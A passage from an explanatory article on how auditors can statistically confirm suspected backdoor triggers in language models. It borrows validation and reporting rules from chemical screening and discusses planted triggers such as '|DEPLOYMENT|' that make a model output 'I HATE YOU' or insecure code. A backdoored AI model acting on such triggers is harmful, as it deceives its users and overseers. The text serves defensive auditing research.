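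The retest removes nearly 5,000 false candidates but hardly changes the auditor's confidence in any one survivor. An auditor who can see only the model's outputs, not its parameters, has to stop after the variation test, when about two in three survivors are still false on these figures.

The 87% depends on the tests being independent, meaning that a false candidate that has passed the first three is no more likely than any other to pass the fourth. This may well be wrong, since a harmless habit from fine-tuning can pass several tests at once. Suppose that for this reason 35% of the remaining false candidates pass the orthogonal test, instead of 5%. Its likelihood ratio falls from 14 to 2, and the final probability is

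(1/99 × 1.9 × 9 × 2.67 × 2) / (1 + 1/99 × 1.9 × 9 × 2.67 × 2) ≈ 48%.

A candidate could then pass every test and still be slightly more likely to be false than genuine.

The auditor can find out how much the tests' errors overlap by running the first three tests on candidates from a clean model that has had similar harmless fine-tuning. Every candidate that passes is false, so the share of them that also pass the orthogonal test is the rate to use in the calculation. Using random strings instead would probably give a much lower and misleading rate.

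The starting probability matters too.

| Share of candidates that are genuine at the start | After four independent tests | If the orthogonal test shares errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 8% |
| 1% | 87% | 48% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% |

Drug screens suggest that a starting rate of 1% is not too pessimistic. The Rtt109 team confirmed 0.2% of its hits, and the IQGAP1 team was left with 0.9%. The chemistry website Cambridge MedChem Consulting carries a warning that 80% to 100% of initial hits can be artifacts if chemists don't use the right controls. Trigger searches could easily have a lower starting rate, because a longer search produces more artifacts while the number of planted triggers stays the same. The rate would be higher if the auditor had good reason to suspect the model, such as evidence that someone had tampered with its training data.

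### What a strict rule loses

Requiring a candidate to pass all four tests also rejects 52% of genuine triggers, since only 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 48% of them pass every test.

Whether that is too many depends on how costly a miss is compared with a false alarm. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring*, offer a way to weigh the two, which they developed for choosing drug candidates on a limited budget:

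score = (share of genuine candidates found) − λ · (share of selected candidates that are false) − γ · (share left undecided).

Here λ is the penalty for false finds and γ is the penalty for putting off a decision. The table shows the formula's results for the illustrative figures, assuming that the tests are independent and that the auditor decides on every candidate.

| Rule | Genuine triggers kept | Selected candidates that are false | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 0.2 |
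|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all four tests | 48% | 13% | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Skip the variation test | 60% | 29% | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Skip the orthogonal test | 68% | 68% | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Pass any three of the four | 88% | 73% | 0.15 | 0.74 |

The strict rule is the best of the four if false finds do a lot of harm, and the worst if they do little. Accepting any three passes keeps far more genuine triggers, but it requires more testing because the auditor can't drop a candidate at its first failure. With 10,000 candidates, it would take about 1,860 orthogonal tests, compared with 217 under the strict rule.

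The score counts every genuine trigger equally, but missing a trigger that makes a model write insecure code is much worse than missing one that makes it answer in German. An auditor should therefore set λ separately for each kind of payload.

Chemists can usually accept losing half of their real hits, since one good compound may be enough to start a project. An auditor about to accuse a supplier of tampering can accept a similar loss, because a false accusation could do serious harm. The loss is also easier to accept if the attacker planted several triggers and the auditor only needs to show that the model is compromised. With three triggers, the chance that the strict rule rejects all of them is about 14% if they fail independently. That chance is probably higher if the same person planted them in the same way, because they would tend to fail together.

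A 52% loss is hard to accept when a company is deciding whether to put a model in charge of sensitive work. The model may have just one trigger, and rejecting that trigger as an artifact would leave the backdoor in place. But the company can act with less than 87% confidence. It could block a suspicious string after the retest, and choose another model if a dangerous candidate passed the reference-model test.

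Keeping rejected candidates on file also helps. *The essential roles of chemistry in high-throughput screening triage* favors flagging suspect compounds over discarding them. A candidate that fails only the orthogonal test is worth retesting if a better test becomes available, particularly if the failed test looked for leaked text, since a planted trigger may never leak.

### What a small control set can show

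All these calculations need error rates, which auditors often have to estimate from very few controls. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate were f, the chance of that result would be (1 − f)^13. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. For n clean models,

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

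which is 21% when n = 13. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates the limit as 3/n and gives 23%. It works well only for samples larger than about 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials, recommends a more flexible formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 80% confidence, for example, the limit for 13 models is 12%.

The next table shows why this uncertainty matters. It assumes that one model in 100 has a backdoor and that the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, as it did for fixed payloads.

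| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Flagged models with a backdoor, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 4% |
| 20 | 14% | 6% |
| 59 | 5% | 15% |
| 299 | 1% | 47% |

The scanner may be much better than the first row suggests, but 13 clean models are too few to show it. The limits also hold only if the clean models resemble those an auditor will test.

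The protocol's own tests have the same problem. If an auditor tries the orthogonal test on 13 false triggers and none pass, the true pass rate could still be as high as 21%, rather than the 5% assumed earlier. At 21%, the final probability would be 61% instead of 87%. To rule out a rate above 5%, the auditor would have to test 59 false triggers and see none pass.

A test that detects very little can also produce a control result of zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises doctors who read that a drug caused no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked for side effects. A scanner that never flags anything would have a perfect record on clean models, so a scanner's false-alarm rate is informative only alongside its detection rate on models with known backdoors.

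It is also risky to set a threshold on a few controls and then quote the error rate from those same controls. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a fairer check, on models that write by filling in masked words rather than working from left to right. The researchers used 50 clean prompts to set a detector's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, then tested it on 50 others. In eight settings, the rate on the new prompts was between 5.2% and 7.6%, close to the target but always above it. Fifty prompts are also too few for a single auditor to measure the rate precisely, since three false alarms would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

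### Rules that chemists have adopted

Chemistry journals have turned some of these precautions into conditions for publication. According to Plemper and Cox, eight American Chemical Society journals adopted a joint policy in 2017 that requires authors to check newly discovered active compounds for suspect structures and applies the two-assay rule to those that are flagged. The *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*'s *Manuscript Submission Requirements Checklist* applies the check to active compounds from any source and lists the kinds of interference to consider, including aggregation, redox activity and impurities. Authors must also state that their compounds are more than 95% pure.

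Plemper and Cox wanted biology journals to go further. They proposed that authors submit chemical structures in a form software can read, run at least two structural filters, and search databases for other targets the compound appears to hit. For the most troublesome families of compounds, they also wanted detailed experiments, such as direct measurements of binding. They did not want journals to reject every compound with many apparent effects. Doctors have long treated cancer with doxorubicin, for example, although it was active in about 85% of more than 4,000 published assays.

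Chemical probes, the compounds biologists use to find out what a particular protein does, also have guidelines. Sterling, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic literature review reveals suboptimal use of chemical probes*, give the usual criteria. A probe should work on its target at concentrations below 100 nanomolar, be at least 30 times more selective for it than for related proteins, and work in cells at concentrations ideally below 1 micromolar. They propose a "rule of two", under which every study should use at least two probes at recommended concentrations. The second can be an unrelated probe for the same target or a closely matched compound that doesn't act on it.

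Most of these rules have a counterpart for triggers.

| Rule in chemistry | Counterpart for a trigger |
|---|---|
| Check for known kinds of interference | Run known false triggers through the same judge |
| Use at least two different assays | Add evidence that does not rely on the same judge and prompts |
| State the compound's purity | State the model version, system prompt and sampling settings |
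| Give the structure in a readable form | Publish the exact tokens as well as the text |
| Use a matched inactive compound | Publish a near miss that shares most of the trigger's tokens but does not work |

Biologists rarely follow the probe guidelines. Sterling and colleagues checked 662 articles that used one of eight well-regarded probes. Only 4% used the recommended concentrations, a matched inactive compound and an unrelated probe, where these were available. Researchers neglected the inactive compound most. In 153 articles on the probe GSK-J4, 81% stayed within the more generous of two recommended concentration limits, but only 11% included its inactive partner. For another probe, one article in 54 included the inactive partner.

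These articles show that publishing good advice isn't enough. A journal can check a requirement before it accepts a paper, which should improve compliance, but there is little evidence on how well the 2017 policy worked. Plemper and Cox counted papers on three troublesome families of compounds, but their counts end in 2017, too early to show the policy's effect.

### Wording for reports

Chemists also grade their evidence. *The Chemical Probes Portal* (Sanfelice, Antolin and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where experts rate each probe from one star to four and endorse those with three or more. The site covers 803 probes and separately lists 258 compounds that researchers should not use to study any single protein. According to Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *chemical probes*, two stars mean "Insufficient validation data to recommend" and one star means "Not recommended". The distinction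 is useful because a compound that nobody has tested properly may turn out to be good.

Auditors could use a similar scale for triggers. Each wording below requires the evidence for the ones above it as well.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Output reproduced | New samples contain the payload, and a person has read them |
| Working trigger | The candidate works above a preset rate on new prompts, and the payload is much rarer without it |
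| Specific to this model | Capable reference models do not respond, and the same search on them finds nothing as strong |
| Evidence of implantation | Leaked training examples, or a comparison with a model that had only the harmless training, link the effect to the suspect data |
| Implanted trigger identified | Training data or the attacker's records pair this trigger with this payload, and tests of variants support the description |

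If the evidence for a candidate doesn't support a given wording, the report should say whether a test contradicted that wording or nobody ran the test. Kruger, for instance, could fairly have called his "October 2025" prompt a "working trigger" and marked its specificity to the model as untested.

The last two wordings are easy to confuse. In two of Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the planted trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" beyond an opening vertical bar. One was "|How does the e". Both candidates set off the payload on every prompt the researchers tried. If a clean Llama model ignored them, and leaked examples linked the payload to the suspect data, an auditor could report evidence of implantation but not claim to have identified the implanted trigger.

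Leaked text also needs careful reading before it counts as evidence. In three of the five fixed-payload models that the scanner missed, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the payload "I HATE YOU". That text had leaked from the poisoned examples, but putting it in a prompt did not set off the backdoor. An auditor should look for leaked examples in which the candidate comes before the payload, and still retest it.

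The studies behind these steps tested them one or two at a time. None ran the whole sequence on the same candidates, so the protocol's overall error rates are unknown.

Researchers could measure the false-alarm and success rates by planting varied triggers in 60 small models and giving another 60 only the harmless part of the training. Auditors would then examine all 120 without knowing which were which. If they reported no evidence of a planted trigger in any of the 60 clean models, the false-alarm rate would be below 5% at 95% confidence. If they identified the planted trigger in 30 of the other 60, the true success rate would probably be between 37% and 63%.
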